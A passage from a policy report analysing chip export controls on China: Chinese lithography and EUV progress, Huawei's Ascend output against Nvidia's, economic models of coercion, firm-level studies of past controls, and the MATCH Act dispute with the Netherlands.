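Many of the critical parts in the new machines come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output for 2026 to delays in those deliveries. As long as China depends on these parts, making its own machines only moves the chokepoint from the Netherlands to Japan. China can still buy some ASML immersion machines under Dutch licences, so for now the domestic machine is mainly useful in case export controls tighten. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would end those purchases. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021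 and 2024, or 45 a year.

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Engineers completed the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where it fills nearly a whole factory floor. It generates EUV light, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had made no working chips, and Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had yet to expose a wafer. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, so building a second one would require either more salvaged parts or a Chinese supply chain that does not exist.

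The power of China's EUV light sources is a good measure of how far it is behind ASML. The film on a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source means a longer exposure and fewer wafers an hour. ASML's production machines use sources of roughly 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source of just over 15 watts, with 90% domestic components, in October 2026. An exposure at 15 watts would take about 40 times as long as one at 600 watts.

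Langdao Silex expects to bring its EUV light source to market in three to five years. Li (2026) names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Once the source is finished, China would still need the mirrors, the moving stages and the other parts of the machine. Specialists whom Jo (2026) interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are futile. If so, a supplier state that believes each announcement will underestimate its own leverage.

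### What SMIC can make

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips by multipatterning on ASML's immersion machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month to get millions of dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. SemiAnalysis concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck.

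That conclusion may be too confident, because other customers want the same wafers. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and the AI chip designer Cambricon was aiming for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that Huawei is building its own factories, which could eventually rival SMIC's capacity.

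Quality is the harder problem for China. SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

SMIC also loses more of what it makes. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes its yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as low and inconsistent, because the work pushes ASML's machines beyond their intended use. Yield falls steeply as dies get bigger. In the simplest model,

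Y = e^(−AD)

where Y is the fraction of dies that work, A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If half of SMIC's dies worked at 400 square millimetres, only 32% would work at 665. These are the approximate sizes of the dies in Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, and in last year's Ascend 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, and it chose smaller dies, probably to get more working ones from each wafer.

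Chinese companies have done far better with the machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip than with lithography. Domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese factories' equipment spending in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition, and reached 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most sales were of machines for older chips and packaging. The Beijing company Naura is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. TrendForce reports that the memory-chip maker YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before Washington restricted the company in 2022, is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese machines.

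These market shares overstate China's independence at the leading edge because they combine all generations of chips. In March 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a Chinese design software company jointly called their country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking for government help, so they had a reason to sound pessimistic. Still, American etching and deposition machines are losing their value as leverage much faster than Dutch lithography machines.

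### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's software

China is better at designing chips than at the other stages of making them, but SMIC's manufacturing ability limits how well those designs perform. The best version of the Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 does nearly seven times as much as the Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

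Huawei's chip compares better when price is included. Assuming the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but that the two tie on how much data they can move to and from memory per dollar. Moving data often limits how fast a trained model can write its answers, so this version of the Ascend may be a much closer substitute for running models than for training them. But it is scarce, because half of the Ascends Huawei will make this year are a cheaper version that moves data less than half as fast.

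Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by joining more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, against 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. The company also keeps beating its own schedule. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early.

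Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips rose from about 507,000 in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 and an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. These figures overstate what China can make on its own. Huawei built its 2024 and 2025 chips largely from a stockpile of more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, which it obtained despite the export controls. The scarcest input is now high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. About a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled.

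Nvidia has a further advantage in software. Developers have written most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and introduces faults. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese alternatives to CUDA as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they have to.

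Many Chinese customers now have to rewrite their code for Huawei's Ascend chips. Eric Xu, a head of Huawei, said in September that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). Each large customer that switches makes it easier for the next, so Nvidia could lose Chinese developers well before its chips lose their lead. Chip design software is harder to replace. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Huawei wants to remove American design software from its supply chain but must write the replacement almost from scratch.

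### Whether the compute gap is widening

If foreign chip output grows faster than China's, the suppliers' lead may be widening even as China improves. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues this and says that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that the direction is right but the size is wrong. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei produces slightly less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei would need a thirteenfold increase to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's output then grew 2.5-fold in 2027, in line with recent growth in AI chip sales, Huawei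 would need about a 33-fold increase over 2026 to reach half of it, which is still out of reach.

Chip counts understate this gap. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136% in a year and about 13% of the world total. That growth nearly matches the world's growth in compute. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects each Nvidia chip to be about 17 times as powerful as each Ascend next year. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made parts, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

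Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei's output grew 3.5-fold a year and Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold, Huawei would need nearly ten years to catch up. A slump in AI investment outside China would shorten that time, because it would slow Nvidia more than Huawei, which Beijing supports.

Estimates of the total compute on each side differ because they count different things:

- Epoch AI's figure of just over 5%, given earlier, counts only what Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips. That share had been falling.
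- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* traces where chips ended up, including those China made itself, and puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and foreign compute that Chinese companies rent, and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total.
- CSIS projected 4.6 million AI chips for China at the end of 2025 and 14.3 million for the United States, a gap of only three to one, but it counted weak and strong chips alike.

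CSIS argues that China's total chip supply matters less than whether it can gather enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American models. CSIS expected China to manage this for a few years, then fall behind once the largest training runs needed millions of chips. China may have fallen behind already. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will hold 141,000 by early 2028. China could have bigger sites that outsiders haven't identified, and CSIS expects it to hide some.

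The supplier states' leverage can shrink even as the gap between American and Chinese output widens, because s compares Chinese output only with what China would otherwise import. Suppose the supplier states would otherwise sell China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips a year, a quantity CFR considers. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents could replace at most 29% of the denied supply in 2026. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year and Huawei's falls to 1% of it, Huawei would still make about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2028, enough to replace nearly half of the denied supply.

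Over the same two years, Huawei's output would drop from 4% of Nvidia's to 1%, while the share of a fixed quantity of chips that it could supply rose from 29% to 48%. The suppliers' leverage is therefore shrinking if Beijing wants only enough compute for its hospitals, factories and armed forces, but it may be growing if Beijing wants to match the American frontier, because that requires more imports every year. An AI treaty that capped frontier training would push China's needs toward a fixed quantity, which would make membership easier for Beijing to accept but weaken the suppliers' threat to withhold chips.

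### Chinese AI chips for other countries

The share of Western chips that a potential haven state could replace with Chinese ones depends mainly on what China is willing to export. The known offers have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, then withdrew the statement. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand of an older Ascend model to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Neither the announcement nor the report established that Huawei had delivered any chips.

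China has few chips to spare. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large orders for this year (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Any chip Huawei exports leaves a Chinese customer waiting, so Beijing would need a political reason to send many abroad.

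That protects the suppliers' leverage over large projects more than over small ones. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is 15,000 chips, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents, which would more than fill one of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about. A state that planned to install 100,000 of Nvidia's current chips would need about 390,000 H100-equivalents to replace them, or 44% of Huawei's output this year. So s may already be close to one for a small secret project, but it is close to zero for a Gulf state that wants to be a world centre of AI.

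Even if a large host could get Ascend chips, it would have trouble using them to attract foreign companies, because those companies have written their software for Nvidia's chips. This is less of a problem for a state that only wants to run AI itself, because developers can adapt China's open-weight models to Chinese hardware.

American chip sales to China also affect how many Ascends other countries can buy. CFR warns that three million H200s would enable China to build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. Chinese companies with enough Nvidia chips would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei could sell the surplus to states outside a treaty. If Washington relaxed its controls to bring China into an agreement, it could lose some of its leverage over potential haven states, unless the agreement also limited China's chip exports.

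## Whether pressure makes China replace foreign technology faster

When Washington stops a Chinese company from buying an American product, a Chinese supplier gains a customer it could not have won on quality, along with the feedback it needs to improve. Officials in Beijing who want larger subsidies can also point to a real loss. Chinese companies that can still buy American parts may start buying worse Chinese ones in case they are cut off too.

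To copy foreign technology, domestic suppliers need imported machines to use and study, spare parts, and engineers who know how to keep the machines running. The same cut-off can remove these inputs. Without them, suppliers may have customers and money but still be unable to make what the customers want. Pressure speeds up substitution only if the extra demand helps suppliers more than the lost inputs hurt them.

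A threat to cut off technology creates most of the fear that a cutoff would, but the target can still buy the inputs it needs to develop replacements. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls, reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' restrictions took full effect. This is a problem for any plan to win treaty members through threats. Drezner's argument that threats work better than sanctions may hold for a single dispute, but each threat also gives the target a reason and some time to prepare for the next one.

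In the earlier worked example, a threat made today was worth $17.5 billion to the suppliers. If past pressure had already sped up the state's replacement of foreign technology by one year, the same threat would be worth $15 billion.

### Why a supplier might promise restraint

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the hegemon, that sells an input other countries need. Each of those countries can also make an imperfect substitute at home. The simplest version of the model concerns financial services such as payment systems, but the logic extends to other inputs that work better as more people use them, such as Nvidia's AI programming platform, CUDA.

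Governments move first. They decide how heavily to tax the hegemon's input, or whether to ban it, and how much to subsidise the substitute. The hegemon then tells each foreign firm to meet its demands or lose the input. A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V°

V is the firm's profit with the input, V° is its profit without it, and T is the cost of meeting the hegemon's demands. The hegemon's power is the gap between V and V°. If nothing restrains the hegemon, it raises T to equal that gap, which leaves the firm with V°.

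A government that foresees this will try to raise V°, because that is all its firms will keep. The home substitute works better when more local firms use it, so every purchase from the hegemon lowers V°. In the simple model, the government therefore does best to ban the import and subsidise the substitute. When every government does this, the hegemon loses all its power, and every country ends up worse off than if the hegemon had been unable to coerce anyone. Clayton and colleagues treat complete separation as an extreme case, but the tendency towards it remains in their more general model.

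Suppose a country earns 100 with the imported input and 60 if it loses the input after years of relying on it. It would earn 75 if it banned the input at the start and built a substitute. An unrestrained hegemon would demand 40 and leave the country with 60, so the country chooses the ban and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon could bind itself to demand only 10, the country would keep 90 and go on buying. Any binding limit between 0 and 25 would leave both sides better off than the ban.

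Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations partly as rules that preserve a powerful country's position by limiting how that country uses its power. An AI treaty could do the same for chips if it fixed in advance what members owed in return for them. If Washington instead asked for treaty membership this year and trade concessions the next, every buyer would have reason to look for another seller.

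Buyers' responses also depend on what the supplier wants from them. In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor study when a small country should subsidise industry to prepare for a dispute with a larger trading partner. If the two disagree moderately about the concession the larger one wants, the small country subsidises industries that would be useful if trade stopped. If they disagree somewhat more, it adds expensive subsidies that prevent the coercion. If the disagreement is slight or very large, it uses subsidies only to improve its terms of trade. A treaty that asked little of a potential haven state might therefore provoke much less stockpiling and subsidy than one that threatened its plans.

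*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Becko and O'Connor's 2024 work on strategic integration as a model in which peacetime industrial and trade policies shape leverage in future conflicts. Clayton and colleagues give an example of such a policy, in which a hegemon subsidises its own producers so that foreigners buy more from them and become more dependent. Export controls instead use up the dependence that earlier sales created.

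The size of the loss depends on how close the supplier is to a monopoly. In the kind of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing a supplier with a share ω of spending on an input multiplies the buyer's effective cost by

(1 − ω)^(−1/(ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one source for another. If ε is 3, losing a supplier with a 95% share raises the cost about 4.5 times. At an 85% share the increase is 2.6 times, and at 75% it is twofold. The first domestic rivals therefore do the most damage to the supplier's leverage.

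Much of this decline has already happened in China's market for chipmaking equipment. With the same ε, the recent fall in the foreign share from about 90% to 65% would cut the cost multiple from 3.2 to 1.7. Advanced lithography is an exception, because the foreign share there remains close to 100%.

The model fits chips imperfectly because the supplier states sell both chips and the tools for making substitutes. They can lower V° directly by withholding those tools, which a country that controls a payment system cannot do as easily. China is also a possible hegemon. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries, so each sale to the rival can also change the rival's power over them. The earlier case of Nvidia sales freeing Huawei's chips for export is an example.

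### Two readings of China's progress

Beijing struggled for years to find customers for Chinese chips and equipment. It has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry since 2014, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%. Through 2021, Chinese buyers mostly preferred foreign equipment.

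CSIS argues that the controls changed those buyers' minds. Domestic toolmakers gained ten percentage points of market share between 2024 and 2025, passing the official target of 30%. Companies that use older chips, which the controls mostly don't cover, also switched to Chinese suppliers in case Washington extended them. The government had asked companies to buy Chinese for years, and the fear of losing supply gave them their own reason to do it.

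Huawei is the usual example because Washington cut it off early, in 2019. By 2024 its Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip bans, describes a similar shift in Huawei's AI chips in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. TSMC made the Ascend 910 in 2019, and by 2022 Huawei was producing a slightly better version in mainland China. But Huawei later relied on dies made by TSMC, so its AI chips are much weaker evidence of substitution than its phones.

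The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours tight controls, notes in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Beijing's national chip fund and its "Made in China 2025" plan came years before American chip controls, which took shape only after 2019. Bresnick argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that strict controls would now add little to China's effort to replace foreign technology. Beijing already assumes that Washington could stop sales at any time, and a pause in the controls does not change that.

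China's policy of replacing foreign technology predates the American controls, but the controls may have made it work faster. Between 2014 and 2021 Beijing had the goal and the money, yet domestic toolmakers made little progress. They made a lot of progress after 2022, which supports CSIS's view.

Other things changed too. The national fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ITIF. China was building many factories for older chips, for which domestic machines are often good enough, and its toolmakers had several more years of experience. Some of the extra money may have been a response to American pressure, in which case it is part of the controls' effect rather than a separate cause.

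Bresnick's argument is more convincing for China than for other countries. If Beijing already expects the worst, another threat changes its expectations little, and the supplier states lose less by making one. A Gulf government that still trusts American supply could change its expectations a great deal after a first threat.

### What firm-level studies found

An American rule from 2007 allows a rare comparison between similar products that Washington did and did not control. The "China Rule" restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before the rule took effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. They followed both groups to 2013, allowing for fixed differences between firms and changes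 in each county's economy.

The controls reduced trade, as intended. Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost US supply.

Affected firms then increased their spending on research and development by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, again relative to the comparison group. Applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%. Private firms accounted for most of the response, although the sample contained too few state-owned firms to say much about them. By 2013, the extra research had not made up for the lost imports, since affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

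Liu and colleagues also studied 1,998 Chinese suppliers to these firms. Those that made the controlled kinds of goods raised their related patent applications by 361%, an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year from a starting level of about 0.02. The records linking suppliers to customers begin in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same links existed earlier. If some suppliers won their customers because they had innovated, the result overstates the effect of the controls.

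The main findings mostly held under other methods, though some became less certain. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a very similar one, the increase in patents was still statistically significant, but the increase in research spending was not. With a third method, which required a smaller sample, most effects were similar in size, but several were no longer significant.

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the New York Fed study that Triolo cites on the costs to American firms, looks at more recent controls from the American side. It identifies 732 Chinese organisations on three American restriction lists and uses supply-chain records to find their American suppliers. It then compares those suppliers with other American exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before each listing to three years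 after.

American suppliers withdrew further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that Washington had not listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared these customers would pass goods on to listed companies or be listed later themselves. A control on a few buyers can therefore give Chinese suppliers a much larger market than Washington intended.

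Listed Chinese companies replaced some of their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. They also appear to have bought more from existing suppliers elsewhere, whose revenues rose. The American suppliers did not find replacement customers within three years. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% after a listing, a combined loss of $130 billion. That leaves them less money for the research that keeps them ahead, although the study found no significant fall in their capital spending.

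China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions had a similar effect on its own customers. They led to new sources of supply and also to innovation in industries that use rare earths, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite.

### What it would take to measure the effect on chips

Measuring the effect of the controls since 2022 requires an estimate of how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without them. A researcher could compare controlled machines with uncontrolled ones that had similar Chinese market shares, subsidies and technical difficulty before the controls. But buyers have also switched to Chinese versions of uncontrolled products because they fear future controls, so the comparison would understate the controls' effect.

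Comparing firms can also overstate how much pressure speeds up replacement. If affected firms hired engineers away from unaffected ones, the gap between the two groups would grow even though China as a whole had gained nothing. Patents and market shares are poor measures in any case, because the supplier states' leverage depends on how many working chips China can make without those states, and at what quality and cost.

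The researcher would also have to decide how to treat Beijing's response. Holding subsidies constant would isolate the effect on companies but would leave out one of the main ways pressure might speed up substitution. A government considering a threat needs to know the total effect, including any subsidies the threat provokes.

The controls have probably sped up the adoption of Chinese products and the effort to improve them. The evidence is much weaker that they have brought forward the date when China can make leading chips on its own. The increase in research on industrial goods after 2007 does not imply that China can build a working EUV machine, and the controls have kept China from getting many of the necessary inputs.

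### Chips, machines, components and servicing

How pressure affects substitution probably depends on what the suppliers withhold. CSIS identifies separate aims for the American controls on chips, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines. The last column of the table is an inference from how each market works.

| Withheld | What Chinese suppliers gain | What China loses | Likely effect on substitution |
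|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | A protected market for designers such as Huawei | Compute | Faster, if China can still buy machines |
| Machines | Customers for domestic toolmakers | Capacity to make advanced chips | Faster for etching and deposition machines, slower for advanced chips |
| Components | Customers for specialised parts makers | The means to build its own machines | Slower, probably for years |
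| Servicing | Work for local engineers | Output from machines it already owns | Slower at first, then a shift to machines that local firms can repair |

Banning chips while selling machines gives China both the reason and the means to replace imports. Selling chips but banning machines weakens both, because Chinese products have to compete with Nvidia's and Chinese factories are limited in what they can make. ITIF prefers something close to this second policy, with looser rules on chips but continued allied controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, including EUV. FDD also wants to keep lithography machines out of China, so the two sides disagree mainly about finished chips.

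Chipmaking machines are also easier to control than chips, which are small and made by the million. CSIS notes that manufacturers make few of these machines and that they are heavy and hard to move, install and maintain. Components fall in between. A small part is easy to hide, but a Chinese toolmaker needs a steady supply of the right one, and the market for a part like an EUV mirror is too small to attract many domestic competitors.

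Unlike a ban on new sales, withholding servicing affects machines that China already has. A lithography machine that nobody can repair soon produces fewer good wafers. The supplier states can probably withhold servicing to full effect only once, because a factory that has lost foreign engineers will train its own people and choose its next machines with that risk in mind.

This suggests that under a treaty, suppliers should offer members finished chips but not the machines to make them. Members would gain compute but still depend on the suppliers for more.

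### The H20 and H200 sales

Washington has twice reopened sales of Nvidia chips to China, which gives some evidence on whether renewed access restores dependence. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. That August the administration authorised licensed sales. FDD reports that Chinese officials and state media responded by warning companies not to rely on American chips, and the internet regulator repeated the warning in September.

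On 8 December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a chip nearly six times as powerful as the H20, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes reports that Beijing would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes. American officials wrote the new policy into the licensing rules in January. CSIS reports that Beijing then discouraged companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips.

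According to Bresnick, Beijing had still not approved H200 imports by mid-June 2026, six months after the announcement. It had told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Reportedly, officials had also told AI companies to run their models on Chinese chips and were considering allowing H200s for advanced research. Huawei said that by September its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. The Shenzhen summit in November did not settle the dispute.

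Bresnick calls China's strategy a portfolio approach. China uses foreign chips where its own are weakest, mainly in training, and reserves much of the remaining market for domestic suppliers. Under these conditions, American sales would give China more compute but do little to slow its replacement of foreign chips.

Beijing's restrictions also support part of the case for open sales. The Chinese government would have little need to ration Nvidia's chips if they didn't threaten Huawei's business. Many Chinese companies would probably buy more if they could, and domestic chipmakers would then lose customers. American sales could therefore slow China's replacement of foreign chips, but only as far as Beijing allowed those sales.

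The two episodes are a poor test of what a lasting promise could achieve. Washington had restricted the H20 only months before it reopened sales, and it could withdraw H200 licences just as easily. In terms of Clayton and colleagues' model, Washington offered access without committing to maintain it, so China still had good reason to protect V°. The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip, and Beijing may have been holding out for better chips or other concessions.

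An offer of chips in exchange for treaty membership would face the same doubts. It could restore Chinese dependence only if Beijing believed that a later American president could not easily cancel it. Even then, Beijing might accept the chips and keep protecting Huawei, unless the treaty also dealt with China's purchasing rules.

### American satellite rules after 1999

When American suppliers lose Chinese customers, most of the sales may go to other foreign firms rather than Chinese ones. In *Decoupling Risks*, written for ITIF, Long (2025) estimates that a complete break in the chip trade with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of that, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. Similarly, American satellite makers lost business to European competitors after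 Washington tightened export rules for satellites in 1999.

In March 1999 the State Department began controlling commercial communications satellites and their parts as munitions. Congress had required this after investigations into technical help that two American companies, Hughes and Loral, gave China following failed rocket launches. A European satellite with controlled American parts then needed American permission to launch from China, which the US government would not give.

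The French company Alcatel Space, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without parts that fell under the American rules. China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on its own rocket in 2007. In 2013 it emerged that some of the parts had fallen under the rules after all. Thales Alenia blamed its American suppliers for misclassifying them.

American industry groups blamed the rules for much of the decline in their share of the world satellite market. Others pointed out that European manufacturers were already becoming stronger and that the collapse of the telecoms boom had reduced orders. The dispute is hard to settle with market-share figures, because customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a single contract could move a country's share by five percentage points. Congress accepted enough of the industry's case to let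 the government relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible system, though the restrictions on China remained.

Alcatel could respond within a few years because it already built competitive satellites and had to replace only the American parts. China has no such head start in advanced lithography. The chip industry's closest equivalents to Alcatel are firms in the other supplier states, such as ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. They could design American parts out of their machines if they lost enough business because of Washington's rules.

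## Whether pressure divides the states that control the supply

The supplier states share their leverage because none of them controls every step of chip production. Some steps are also split between them. American and Japanese companies sell competing etching and deposition tools, so a cut-off works only if both governments maintain it.

Suppose a target could buy what it needs from any of three countries, and each government has an 80% chance of keeping to a joint threat. If they decide independently, the chance that all three keep to it is 0.8³, or 51%. That is close to the p of 50% in the earlier example, where today's threat was worth $17.5 billion. If lost sales reduce one government's chance to 50%, p falls to 32% and the threat is worth $11.2 billion, too little to persuade a state to join if its net cost of membership is $12 billion. In practice the decisions aren't independent,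 because governments watch one another and one defection makes the next more likely.

A promise of access needs the same unity. A treaty member waiting for Nvidia chips depends on an American licence, a Taiwanese factory and usually South Korean memory, so the government of any of these countries could hold up delivery.

A cut-off costs some suppliers much more than others. If ASML stops selling to China, every state that fears Chinese military AI gains some security, but the Netherlands loses the revenue.

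### What the MATCH Act would forbid

The U.S. and Dutch governments are now arguing over a bill that would impose such a loss. In April 2026, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would require a licence for every immersion DUV machine or component going to China, and officials would have to refuse the licence as a matter of policy. The same would apply to servicing, which covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. The bill also covers tools for making the vertical connections in the stacked memory that China needs for its AI chips.

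Chinese toolmakers would lose access to any part that American law can reach. That could include some of the Japanese parts in China's new lithography machines.

The administration would have 150 days to persuade the other toolmaking countries to adopt matching controls. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to control that country's machines itself. The foreign direct product rule already extends American law to some foreign goods. A separate rule covers goods with enough American content, normally more than 25% of their value for exports to China. The bill would lower that threshold to zero. It would also cover any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine contains one.

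Washington would have leverage beyond the legal claim. ASML's Cymer division makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines, and the bill would let officials restrict how ASML used such parts.

The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, later proposed a somewhat softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute |
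|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no express policy of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Under both texts, Washington could lift its controls on an ally's exports once the ally had adopted controls of its own, and would reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best path, but requires officials only to brief Congress on possible incentives.

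Both texts also exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing. South Korea and Taiwan would therefore lose much less than the Netherlands and Japan.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. The loss could be smaller because ASML could sell some of the machines to other customers, but it could not replace the income from servicing machines already in China.

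### The bill's progress in Congress

Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but that vote was on the whole bill. The two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, has published a letter urging House leaders to keep the chip provisions in it.

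As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the MATCH Act. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicts a vote in mid-December and says the bill is almost certain to pass while it remains tied to the defence budget. Negotiators could still drop the bill or choose the longer deadline.

### The Dutch case and the sponsors' reply

Dutch ministers went to Washington twice this spring and summer to discuss the bill (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected it, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China (Quell, *Trade minister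 hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

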